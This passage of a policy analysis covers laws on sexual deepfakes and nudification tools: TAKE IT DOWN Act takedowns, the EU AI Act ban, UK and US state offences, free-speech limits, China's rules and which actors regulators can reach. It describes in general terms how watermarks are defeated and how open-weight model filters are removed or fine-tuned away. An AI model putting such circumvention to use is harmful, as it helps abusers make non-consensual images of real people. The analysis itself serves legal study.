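The second part of the Take It Down Act, which has applied since 19 May 2026, regulates platforms. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), a guide by the American law firm WilmerHale, explains that it covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. These platforms must provide a way to report such an image, remove it within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties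 and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

An earlier experiment suggests that legal pressure can make a large difference. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude pictures to X and reported half under its rules on non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. American law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints. The test covered one platform and few pictures, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Hindi (2026) reached the same conclusion in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, written for the University of Michigan when the new duty took effect.

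Most large platforms had a reporting procedure by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* covers 16 apps and platforms, all of which had one except Apple's App Store. Some procedures were hard to find or use. Bluesky's, for instance, appeared to require an account, which a victim may not have. Indicator didn't test whether the platforms removed pictures once they were reported.

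*Mapping the Burden* (2026), a review published in June by Harvard University's Applied Social Media Lab, found that the dominant platforms tend to keep a reported image visible while they verify the report, and that most disclose little about what they remove. Even a platform that meets the deadline can leave an image up for two days, long enough for everyone at a school to see it.

The FTC opened a complaints website in May, wrote to large technology companies and sent warnings to 12 nudification sites, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. These warnings extend a takedown law to companies that make images, but the companies' duty to remove an image still depends on a request, which a woman can't make if she doesn't know that a colleague has used such a site to create an image of her.

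In September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), but by early December it didn't appear to have announced a case against a platform under the Act or published the number of complaints. In May, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include their removal figures in their regular transparency reports. Without such figures or a repeat of the X experiment, nobody outside the companies can tell how often they meet the deadline. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data on sexual deepfake forums can't show this either, because they end in September 2025, almost eight months before the duty applied.

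The Act also encourages platforms to remove too much, because it protects them if they take down a lawful picture in good faith, while leaving up an unlawful one can cost $53,088. If a platform sees a 1% chance that a report is valid and that the FTC will fine it for doing nothing, ignoring the report has an expected cost of about $531, while removing the picture costs almost nothing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told Indicator that platforms would "shoot first, ask questions never". She was particularly concerned about false reports against transgender people and sex workers, and about political speech that the government dislikes. She also expected uneven enforcement, with little pressure on platforms close to the administration. There is no published count of wrongful removals yet, so the size of this harm is as uncertain as the benefit.

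Takedown works best on large public platforms that intend to obey the law. As Indicator points out, many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages, where victims can't see them, or on sites that don't intend to remove them. People who have saved a picture can also upload it again, and if they change it slightly, the Act's duty to look for identical copies may not apply.

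### Labels and watermarks

A label shows the audience that something is synthetic. A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. If the platform displays a prominent warning, either can help when the harm depends on deception, as with a fake speech by a politician.

Labels help much less with sexual deepfakes. *Combatting deepfakes* points out that many sites openly label their images as AI-generated, and that the women shown still feel humiliated and distressed. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which Harvard researchers repeatedly made small changes to a watermarked output, keeping those that didn't reduce its quality, until software could no longer detect the watermark. They concluded that a determined attacker would probably always succeed. But a watermark that an expert can remove may still help catch careless users.

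Users of an open-weight model may not have to attack the watermark, because they can leave out a separate watermarking program as easily as Stable Diffusion's filter. Building the watermark into the weights makes it harder to remove, but fine-tuning may weaken it. Özcan and colleagues hope that better watermarks and tracing could eventually make it safer to release more capable models, but concede that people can get around current versions.

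Labels also work only if someone checks them. A bank could scan incoming calls for known watermarks, but a grandmother answering the phone can't. A fraudster also has a strong incentive to choose a voice model that doesn't add watermarks.

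## What the law requires of toolmakers, hosts and users

EU law now requires providers of systems that generate images, video or audio to watermark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Fraudsters would want to avoid such a watermark. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the EU went much further on sexual material by banning some of the tools that generate it.

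### The EU ban

The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act. The ban adds two entries to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited AI practices. One covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, if the person hasn't consented to the material being made. The other covers systems that make CSAM, regardless of consent.

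The AI Act sets different rules for providers and deployers. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity.

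A provider can break the ban in two ways. The simpler one is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Regulators can establish that purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation.

The other way concerns systems with some different purpose, such as general image editors. Offering one is illegal if all of these conditions hold:

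1. The system's design, training, capabilities or interface make the prohibited material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get that outcome without "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The word "reproducible" presumably excludes a one-off result. Developers can also keep improving a model's ability to draw bodies, because the legislators said the ban should not prevent providers from developing technical capabilities.

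Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse prohibited requests, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and having a procedure for acting on complaints. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create legal duties themselves.

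The regulation sets no error rate, so it is unclear whether the 98.4 per cent that OpenAI reported for Sora 2 would be enough. The adopted wording requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, but it drops the word "effective". Summaries such as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which describes the required safeguards as "reasonable, proportionate and effective", can therefore mislead.

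The duty to correct misuse may matter as much as the duty to prevent it. A company whose filter fails in an unexpected way may still have had adequate safeguards, but it has to act once it learns of the failure. Under this rule, xAI could not lawfully have left Grok's image editing unchanged for months after the first press reports, at least for pictures within the ban.

### What the ban leaves out

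The ban would not have covered many of Grok's pictures. Recital 12 limits "intimate parts" essentially to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts or nipples. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these and no sexually explicit activity. A system that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini therefore stays legal under this ban, however humiliating the picture. Removing a woman's hijab is also outside the ban. Counts of Grok's output that included swimwear therefore don't measure how many images the ban would now forbid a similar system to make.

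Cartoons and physically impossible bodies don't count as realistic, but a realistic body in an absurd setting does. The resemblance need not be perfect. Realistic nudes of adults who don't exist remain legal, but the CSAM rule also covers wholly synthetic material. The ban can cover a cloned voice in a sexual recording. It does not cover voice fraud or political deepfakes, for which the AI Act relies mainly on marking and disclosure.

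Another exclusion covers edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual activity. Recital 12 gives the examples of brightening a picture or changing its background. Read literally, the exclusion could also protect a program that puts someone's face on an existing pornographic video, because the bodies and the activity stay the same. Legislators can hardly have wanted this, since face-swapping was the original way to make sexual deepfakes. A court could avoid this result by treating the finished video as newly generated material about the person whose face it shows.

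The ban applies to deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. An advertising agency doesn't break it by editing landscapes with an unsafe program, or by accidentally producing a nude picture.

A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home probably doesn't break the EU AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The pupil may still commit a crime under national law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publicly sharing such images when this is likely to cause serious harm.

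The Act doesn't apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, or to most development and testing before a system reaches the market. Recital 13 also allows testers to check whether a system complies with the CSAM ban, but only where national law gives them a defence. A test that is lawful in one member state might therefore be a crime in another.

### Fines and guidance

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that large companies face the higher of the two figures, and small and medium-sized firms the lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could thus face a fine of €700 million. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million could face at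 most €140,000, which it might regard as a business expense.

The lower cap makes sense for a small company whose safeguards prove inadequate, but much less for a business that exists to produce prohibited material. Under the ban, both infringe the same article. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would matter more to such a business than the fine.

The European Commission hasn't issued final guidelines yet. It published a draft on the day the ban took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Its existing guidelines on Article 5 predate the new entries. Even final guidelines won't bind the courts, so some of the uncertainties below may last until someone challenges a decision.

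### Applying the ban to an app and an open model

A purpose-built nudification app is the easiest case to judge. If its operator advertises that it undresses people without their consent, the app is illegal whatever filters it has. Renaming it a fashion app would not help the operator much, because the app would still foreseeably and reproducibly undress people. The law also covers operators based outside the EU if they offer the app there, and operators who give the app away as part of a business.

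An app that makes nude pictures only of consenting adults can remain legal. Under Recital 12, its provider should be able to collect each person's consent reliably and prove it later. A checkbox like those several voice-cloning services used would probably not meet that standard.

A general open-weight image model is much harder to judge. The Act exempts many systems with free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5. Recital 12 does make some allowance for open release, because corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases". A developer presumably doesn't have to recall its weights if that is impossible, but it could publish a safer version or remove a dangerous one from its own page.

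However, it is unclear whether a file of weights is an "AI system". The ban applies only to systems, and the AI Act treats models separately. According to Recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, a developer that publishes only weights has not placed a system on the market, but someone who lets people use the same model through a web page has.

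The new rule could also be read to cover bare weights. It refers to a system's "training" and "architecture", which are largely properties of the model, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases without requiring an interface. Many developers also publish code that runs the model, and sometimes a demonstration, which makes it easier to call the whole package a system. If bare weights fall outside the ban, it will not cover the developers that Kamachee and colleagues regard as a bottleneck.

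If the release counts as a system, its legality may depend on the phrase "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. Leaving out a separate filter, as home users could with Stable Diffusion's, is probably not significant, while fine-tuning a model on thousands of pictures probably is. Loading an adapter that somebody else made is harder to classify, because its maker altered the model's abilities but the user only has to download a file. The law doesn't specify whose effort counts. If only the user's effort counts, far more models would fall within the ban.

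The test of adequate safeguards raises the same dilemma as ControlAI's proposal for negligence liability, because even the best published safeguards for model weights are weak. A developer could argue that it matched the state of the art by using them, but adequate safeguards must also prevent abuse or sufficiently reduce it. The allowance for open releases and the exception for significant modification both support a lenient reading, but neither specifies how effective the safeguards must be.

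It is still unclear what the Act requires a developer to do about model weights that it published years ago and that now circulate through other people's websites. "Placing on the market" means first making a system available in the EU, and the early versions of Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022. The Act's transitional relief for certain older high-risk systems expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected, which suggests that Article 5 applies to older systems too.

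### When someone removes the safeguards

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, says that if someone deliberately removes an open model's safeguards, the result counts as a new system for which that person is liable. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for something similar, but the adopted provisions don't state such a rule. The Act's detailed article on when a person who changes a system becomes its provider applies to high-risk systems, not prohibited ones.

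The ordinary definition of a provider often leads to much the same result. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model, turns it into an app and sells access under a new name has developed and marketed a system. An app whose purpose is nudification is illegal whatever the original developer did.

A hobbyist who uploads the altered model for free may fall outside the prohibition. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that making a system available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. A free download that promotes a paid service would probably qualify, while an anonymous upload by someone with no business might not. If the hobbyist uploads only weights or an adapter, it is again uncertain whether that counts as a system.

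Someone who alters a model for private use is even less likely to be covered. "Putting into service" can include supplying a system for one's own use, so a regulator might treat this person as a provider. But a provider must also act under its own name or trademark, which poorly describes someone running a program at home.

The original developer may still be responsible. Under Recital 12, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. If anyone can switch off a filter by changing one setting, a regulator could pursue both the developer and whoever distributed the unfiltered version.

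### Whether a host is a provider

A site that stores a model for someone else usually didn't develop it and doesn't offer it under its own name, so it is probably not the provider. It might be a distributor, which the Act defines as another party in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU. But the ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and doesn't separately mention distribution by a later party.

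The AI Act also preserves the liability rules of the Digital Services Act. These rules generally protect a host from liability for illegal material that users store, unless the host knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Hosts have no general duty to examine every upload, but a precise complaint about a nudification tool can give a host this knowledge, and the host may then be liable if it doesn't act.

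Hugging Face's Spaces fit these categories less neatly than stored files do. A Space has an interface and runs on a server, so it is much easier to call an AI system. AI Forensics easily got the models behind leading Spaces to undress a woman, which also suggests that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. The person who created a Space seems more likely to be its provider than Hugging Face does, but the company supplies the computing and the public page. A regulator could argue that this is more than storage, though the text doesn't settle the point.

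### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, contains separate criminal offences for CSAM generators and nudification tools. An offence in an earlier Act applies to people who make or request sexual deepfakes of adults.

| Offence | Conduct it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM image generators | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering one | Official legislation website marks the section "Prospective" |
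| Nudification tools | Making, adapting, supplying or offering one | Police guidance published in October 2026 |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Creating one, or requesting its creation, without consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |

Under section 72 of the 2026 Act, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating CSAM or "facilitating" its creation. The word "facilitating" helps the offence cover adapters, which can't make a picture without a base model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

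The label "Prospective" means a provision is not yet in force, though the website warns that its text may be out of date. Kingsley Napley (2026), a London law firm, wrote in May that the Act would take effect on 29 June. But different parts of a British Act often start on different dates, so a general date doesn't establish that the offence in section 72 is in force.

The nudification offence comes from section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, and applies to someone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing "for use as a generator" of such images. It does not cover possession, so it is narrower than the offence for CSAM generators. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for police on 15 October, which suggests the offence was in force by then or soon would be. The guidance also covers three related sections of the Sexual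 Offences Act.

Both offences refer to what a thing is made or adapted "for". That wording fits a nudification app, or an adapter trained to make abuse images of a particular child. It fits a general image model poorly, even if the developer knows that some customers will misuse it. Britain therefore has a clear rule against dedicated tools, while the EU's rule is less clear but can also cover general tools with poor safeguards. Prosecutors may still have to prove what a tool was for, and an app's advertisements could be their best evidence.

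A user commits an offence by making a sexual deepfake of an adult who did not consent, if the user did not reasonably believe that they had. The offence applies even if the user never shares the image. It comes from *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, a part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill* gives 6 February 2026 as the date when this offence and that of requesting such an image took effect. The pupil whom the AI Act probably doesn't cover could therefore be committing a crime in England.

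In November 2025, while the 2026 Act was still before Parliament, the British government announced an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, including the IWF, to test lawfully whether models could produce CSAM. Authorised testers could run more direct tests than Creţu and colleagues, who had to use pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in. The amendment would not help independent researchers without authorisation.

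### American laws on tools

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU ban, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't prohibit the software. States have begun to address the software in different ways.

Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025, on sexual deepfakes, takes into account whether the software's developer had adopted reasonable safeguards against its use to make them. This resembles the EU's approach to general systems and has the same difficulty with downloadable weights. A court would have to decide whether a filter is a reasonable safeguard if the developer knows that users can delete it.

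Minnesota's law targets the act of nudification. A 2025 draft of the bill would have required websites and apps to stop people in the state from using software to undress an identifiable person. The penalty would have been up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so even a small host could have owed up to $50 million for 100 unlawful downloads. xAI challenged the state's nudification ban in court in 2026.

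California concentrates on businesses. Since January 2026, people depicted in sexual deepfakes have been able to sue anyone who knowingly helps to make or distribute them. The law also covers web hosts, payment processors and other suppliers to deepfake pornography services. If a supplier receives evidence that a service is breaking the law and keeps supplying it for more than 30 days, the law presumes that the supplier is violating it too. The supplier therefore has a financial reason to drop the service, even if it never sees an image.

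Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which covers voices as well as pictures, allows people to sue someone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's likeness or voice without authorisation. An adapter made to imitate one singer could qualify. A general text-to-speech program probably wouldn't, even if some customers use it mainly to imitate people without permission, because that isn't the program's primary purpose.

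A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, has a similar but narrower provision. The version introduced in April 2025 would give people a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would make someone liable for offering a product or service primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". Liability would also depend on whether the product has any other significant commercial purpose and how its supplier markets it.

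This wording covers a model of a named actress much more clearly than a nudification app that works on anyone. The bill would therefore have applied to many of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, but probably not to Stable Diffusion. Its exceptions for uses such as news and satire don't apply to sexually explicit replicas.

Victims and officials have also used older laws to sue app operators. San Francisco's case against nudification sites relied on California's law against unfair business practices. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the operator of an app that a classmate had used on her photograph, asking the court to order the operator to delete the images. Meta has sued a nudification company in Hong Kong to stop it advertising on Meta's platforms. In January 2026 a woman whose pictures Grok had altered sued xAI, arguing among other things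 that the product was defectively designed. A design claim is promising against a company that controls a hosted service but would be harder to apply to weights that somebody else has modified.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, gives hosts a strong defence. It generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, so a host could invoke it in many state-law cases over an uploaded model. A company whose own model generates the image has a weaker defence because it helped create the material, though courts haven't fully settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI. The law doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal charges.

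### Free speech and software

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits these laws because publishing software can be a form of speech, and because a ban on software can prevent people from making lawful pictures.

Courts considered whether source code is protected speech when the US government tried to control encryption programs. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a mathematician's source code was speech and that the government couldn't constitutionally require him to get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, so it isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, reasoning that programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have more room to regulate code because code also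 makes computers perform tasks.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court treated a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it. Because the law applied to what the program did, the court used a less demanding test than it would apply to a law against expressing an opinion. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

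This precedent helps states that ban software made specifically for nudification, because such a program has a function and few people read it for its ideas. But DVD-unlocking software does the same thing whatever film is on the disc, whereas a nudification law depends on what the resulting picture shows. A court might therefore decide that the law regulates content and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

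Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because nobody writes or reads the individual numbers. But researchers share weights to communicate results, and a developer could argue that they reflect its choices about what a model should produce. The encryption cases don't settle whether weights are protected, but they suggest that requiring government permission to publish weights would be harder to defend in court than penalizing people who knowingly supply a tool made for abuse.

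The second limit is clearest in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned sexual images that appeared to show children, including computer-generated ones made without any real child. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers, help them groom victims and make it harder to prosecute people for real images. The Supreme Court disagreed and struck down the provisions because they covered material that was neither obscene nor a record of a crime against a child. It held that the government could not ban lawful speech merely to suppress unlawful speech.

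That principle is a serious problem for a law against every model that can make illegal images, since such models also make many lawful ones, but a smaller problem for a law against adapters made to depict real children. The Supreme Court left in place a separate ban on altering pictures of identifiable children, noting that these images affect the interests of real children. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such pictures.

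Congress responded to the ruling in 2003 with a law against obscene images of children, which applies even if the child doesn't exist. Prosecutors in Wisconsin used it against a man accused of making thousands of such images with Stable Diffusion and sending some to a boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about private possession, but let the other charges proceed. The government appealed. If the judge's reasoning is right, a state would struggle to punish someone merely for keeping a model that can produce such images of fictional children. Britain plans to punish people for keeping generators built to make sexual images of children.

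For adults, the closest precedents concern real intimate pictures shared without consent. The supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota upheld laws against such sharing in 2019 and 2020, largely because the laws protect privacy. That argument doesn't fully apply to deepfakes, which reveal no secret about the victim's body. But the victim still loses control over a sexual depiction of herself, and a realistic fake can cause similar harm. A law restricting tools is even further from these precedents, because it applies before anyone has made or shared a picture.

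Political deepfake laws have fared worse in court. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged two California laws from 2024. A federal judge blocked and later struck down one that restricted deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it suppressed too much protected speech. The judge held that Section 230 prevented the state from enforcing the other, which required large platforms to remove or label such material. Laws on sexual deepfakes may still survive because political speech receives especially strong protection, but a law that treats all deepfakes alike would be easier to challenge.

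A narrowly written ban on software made or marketed for non-consensual nudification has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. A duty to put safeguards on every image generator is more vulnerable, particularly if it leads developers to block satire, art or consensual adult material. Section 230 can separately block a state law that regulates hosts, even if the law satisfies the First Amendment.

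### China's rules

China regulates synthetic media mainly through the companies that offer it to the public. Its deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' identities, check requests and results, and keep records. A service that edits faces or voices must tell its users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. This written requirement is stricter than the declarations that Consumer Reports found at several American voice-cloning companies, though it doesn't prove that the user got consent.

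The Chinese rules also apply to tool suppliers. Companies that provide models or templates for generating or editing faces and voices must carry out security assessments, and app stores must check whether their apps meet certain requirements. Since September 2025, further rules have required visible labels on much synthetic content and hidden marks in its files. They also forbid supplying tools for maliciously removing these labels.

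China's separate rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research and development that the public there can't use. They weren't written to control the worldwide spread of model weights. A Chinese user of Alibaba's or Tencent's own app may therefore have to verify their identity, while a foreign user can use the same company's open video model without a check. The rules also serve the state's interest in controlling political speech. Records that help police find someone who made a sexual deepfake can also identify someone who mocked an official.

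## Which actors the rules can reach

A law on deepfake tools works only against people whom authorities can identify and who have something to lose if they ignore it. A company that sells services in Europe or America has customers, staff and bank accounts there. The anonymous owner of a nudification site may have none of these, but still relies on other companies for a web address, a way to take payments and a supply of visitors.

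### Large closed developers

Companies that run their models on their own servers are the easiest to regulate. A government can require them to check consent, filter requests and results, keep logs, admit outside testers and withdraw a feature that people misuse. They also lose users as soon as a country blocks them, which probably explains why Grok's developer promised better safeguards so soon after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it.

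Private organisations can also take these companies to court, and they sometimes get results faster than a regulator. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, brought summary proceedings over Grok, and the court granted all its claims on 26 March, less than three months after the surge of sexualised images on X. The European Commission still hadn't decided its own case in December. Offlimits relied on existing law, including privacy, data protection and portrait rights, so it didn't have to wait for the EU's ban on nudification tools.

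Large companies can afford to challenge the rules in court. xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's nudification law, and in September 2026 a judge refused. According to Techdirt, the judge reasoned that a company that waits almost three months to sue can't easily claim irreparable harm, which courts normally require before they suspend a law ahead of a trial. The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Techdirt argues that it isn't, partly because the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even to images made with consent.

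A company can also comply in only some of its products. In January, X restricted Grok's public account while the website and app remained more permissive, so a regulator has to name every product an order covers.

### Developers of open-weight models

Rules for open-weight developers have to apply before publication, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A government could require a developer to test what its model does after fine-tuning, to document how it filtered the training data, and to offer the model as a hosted service before releasing the weights.

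Developers in Europe and America have offices and investors that courts can reach. An American class action against SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Stability AI, which published Stable Diffusion, may show how far developers' liability extends. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that new plaintiffs joined the suit in July, alleging that people had used the two companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

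The case against Stability AI looks harder to prove than the one against SpaceXAI, which runs Grok and should have records of what users made with it. The plaintiffs would presumably have to show that a version of Stability AI's model produced the images, and then answer the defence that somebody else had modified it. If they won, every open-weight developer would have a reason to test more carefully, and some might stop publishing weights.

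The EU ban could reach China's Alibaba and Tencent, though less easily than a European developer. They developed two of the four video model families that Kamachee and colleagues linked to sexual content. Alibaba sells cloud computing and consumer goods in Europe, and its worldwide revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025. A fine of 7 per cent of that revenue, the maximum under the ban, could approach $10 billion. The Commission or a national authority would first have to establish that the ban covers published weights, which is uncertain. A Chinese university laboratory or start-up with no European business would face much less risk.

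Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an investigation for Indicator, found that at least two leading nudification sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The labels may be wrong, but if they are right, the remedy depends on who runs the model. A cloud company that runs it for the site can cut the site off. If the site's operator runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, no one, including Alibaba, can switch it off remotely.

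### Hosts and the people who modify models

A government can require model-hosting platforms to delete abusive tools that people report, block known copies of them, and test the models they run for visitors. The largest hosts are companies with income to protect, which is why pressure from payment processors worked on Civitai. A host can limit its costs by acting only on individual complaints, so a duty to respond to complaints will achieve less than a duty to test.

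When one host becomes stricter, its users may move to another. Reddit closed an early deepfake community with over 90,000 subscribers in February 2018. Ding and colleagues recount that many members moved to a site that specialised in sexual deepfakes and offered technical help to people making them. That site stayed open until 2025, when a service provider cut it off.

The people who modify models are much harder to reach than the hosts. Britain's new offences cover making an adapter for creating abuse images, but the police must identify the maker, and the host may have only an email address. A law could require hosts to verify the identity of anyone who uploads a model of a real person. That would deter some uploaders, but others would use a host in another country or share files directly.

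Hosts can still do a lot to limit supply without knowing who the uploaders are. A single account had uploaded nearly 3 per cent of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai. Suspending the most prolific accounts would therefore slow new supply more than suspending the same number at random, until their owners returned under other names.

### App operators

The operators of nudification apps have the weakest legal defence because their product exists to do what the law prohibits. A court can order them to close the service, delete the images and pay damages, but the operators are hard to find.

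San Francisco's lawsuit was most effective against operators who could be found. In its complaint, the San Francisco City Attorney (2024) attributed the spread of nudification sites to the misuse of open-source image models, but the city sued the site operators. Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reports that a company in New Mexico agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. Another developer refused to stop, arguing that his tool was protected speech and that Section 230 gave him immunity.

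In October 2025, a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind a deepfake app. Most earlier lawsuits were against people who had made or shared the images, according to Indicator. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* quotes one of her lawyers as saying that the company is in the British Virgin Islands, and reports that even finding the defendants has been a challenge.

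Both major app stores had already removed that app without a court judgment, and most social networks had removed it too, but its operator still offered it through a website and a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The main site received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator.

Meta sued a nudification company in Hong Kong over advertising, but the lawsuit didn't end such advertising on Meta's platforms. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools there during 2025, and in December 2026 Mantzarlis still found some for the platform behind one of the leading sites. Meta can refuse advertisements without going to court, so better checks on new advertisers would probably achieve more than suing them one at a time.

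Authorities can also seize a site's web address without catching its owner. In September 2026, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) announced what the office called the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. Investigators used a court order to take 12 addresses and said they would watch for the same sites at new addresses. Greig reports that the district attorney declined to say whether arrests or charges would follow. French police did arrest a suspect in the American seizure in June, and that suspect will find it harder to start again.

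American courts have unusual power over web addresses because an American company runs the registry for every address ending in .com, wherever the owner lives. An operator can avoid this by switching to an ending that another country controls, though it will lose visitors who know only the old address. The sites seized in 2026 published or sold finished deepfakes, so these cases show that seizing addresses works but not how much it would reduce the use of nudification tools.

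### App stores, payments, advertising and search

Since many operators are out of reach, officials have turned to the companies that do business with them. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, 2026, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*). A cease-and-desist letter is a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit, not a court order.

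Removing an app from a store mainly affects people who find tools by browsing there, many of whom are young. For websites, other services matter more. In 2025, Indicator found that five of ten leading nudification sites used Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and protects them from attacks, and that six let visitors sign in with a Google account. One popular service was paying X for a blue badge on its account. Over a year later, Mantzarlis found that leading sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google.

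Losing any one of these services would do limited damage. A site that can't offer a Google login can ask for an email address instead, and Cloudflare has competitors. Payment is harder to replace, because a few card networks handle most online purchases and many customers, especially teenagers, would struggle to pay in cryptocurrency.

A user may not have to pay an undressing site for a first image. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Cutting off a site's payments would therefore not prevent the first image, but it would deprive the operator of the money to rent computers, and the free samples would probably stop eventually.

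So far, much of the pressure on these intermediaries has consisted of requests for voluntary action. Ding and colleagues cite letters to search engines and payment processors from the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of American states. California's law puts legal pressure on suppliers, but its 30-day deadline starts only once they have received evidence against a site. A vaguer duty could lead a payment company to drop lawful adult businesses as a precaution.

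*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, argues that the EU's strongest duties now apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. It calls for the EU to impose duties on app stores, payment providers, web hosts and the companies that register web addresses. It suggests borrowing Britain's "failure to prevent" liability, under which a company can be responsible for certain crimes committed for its benefit unless it had reasonable procedures to stop them.

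The evidence comes from a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. These links vary greatly in seriousness. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time, while 22 members had a page that put their biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. Such a page may contain no illegal image, so a takedown law might not cover it, even though it directs visitors to a tool for making one.

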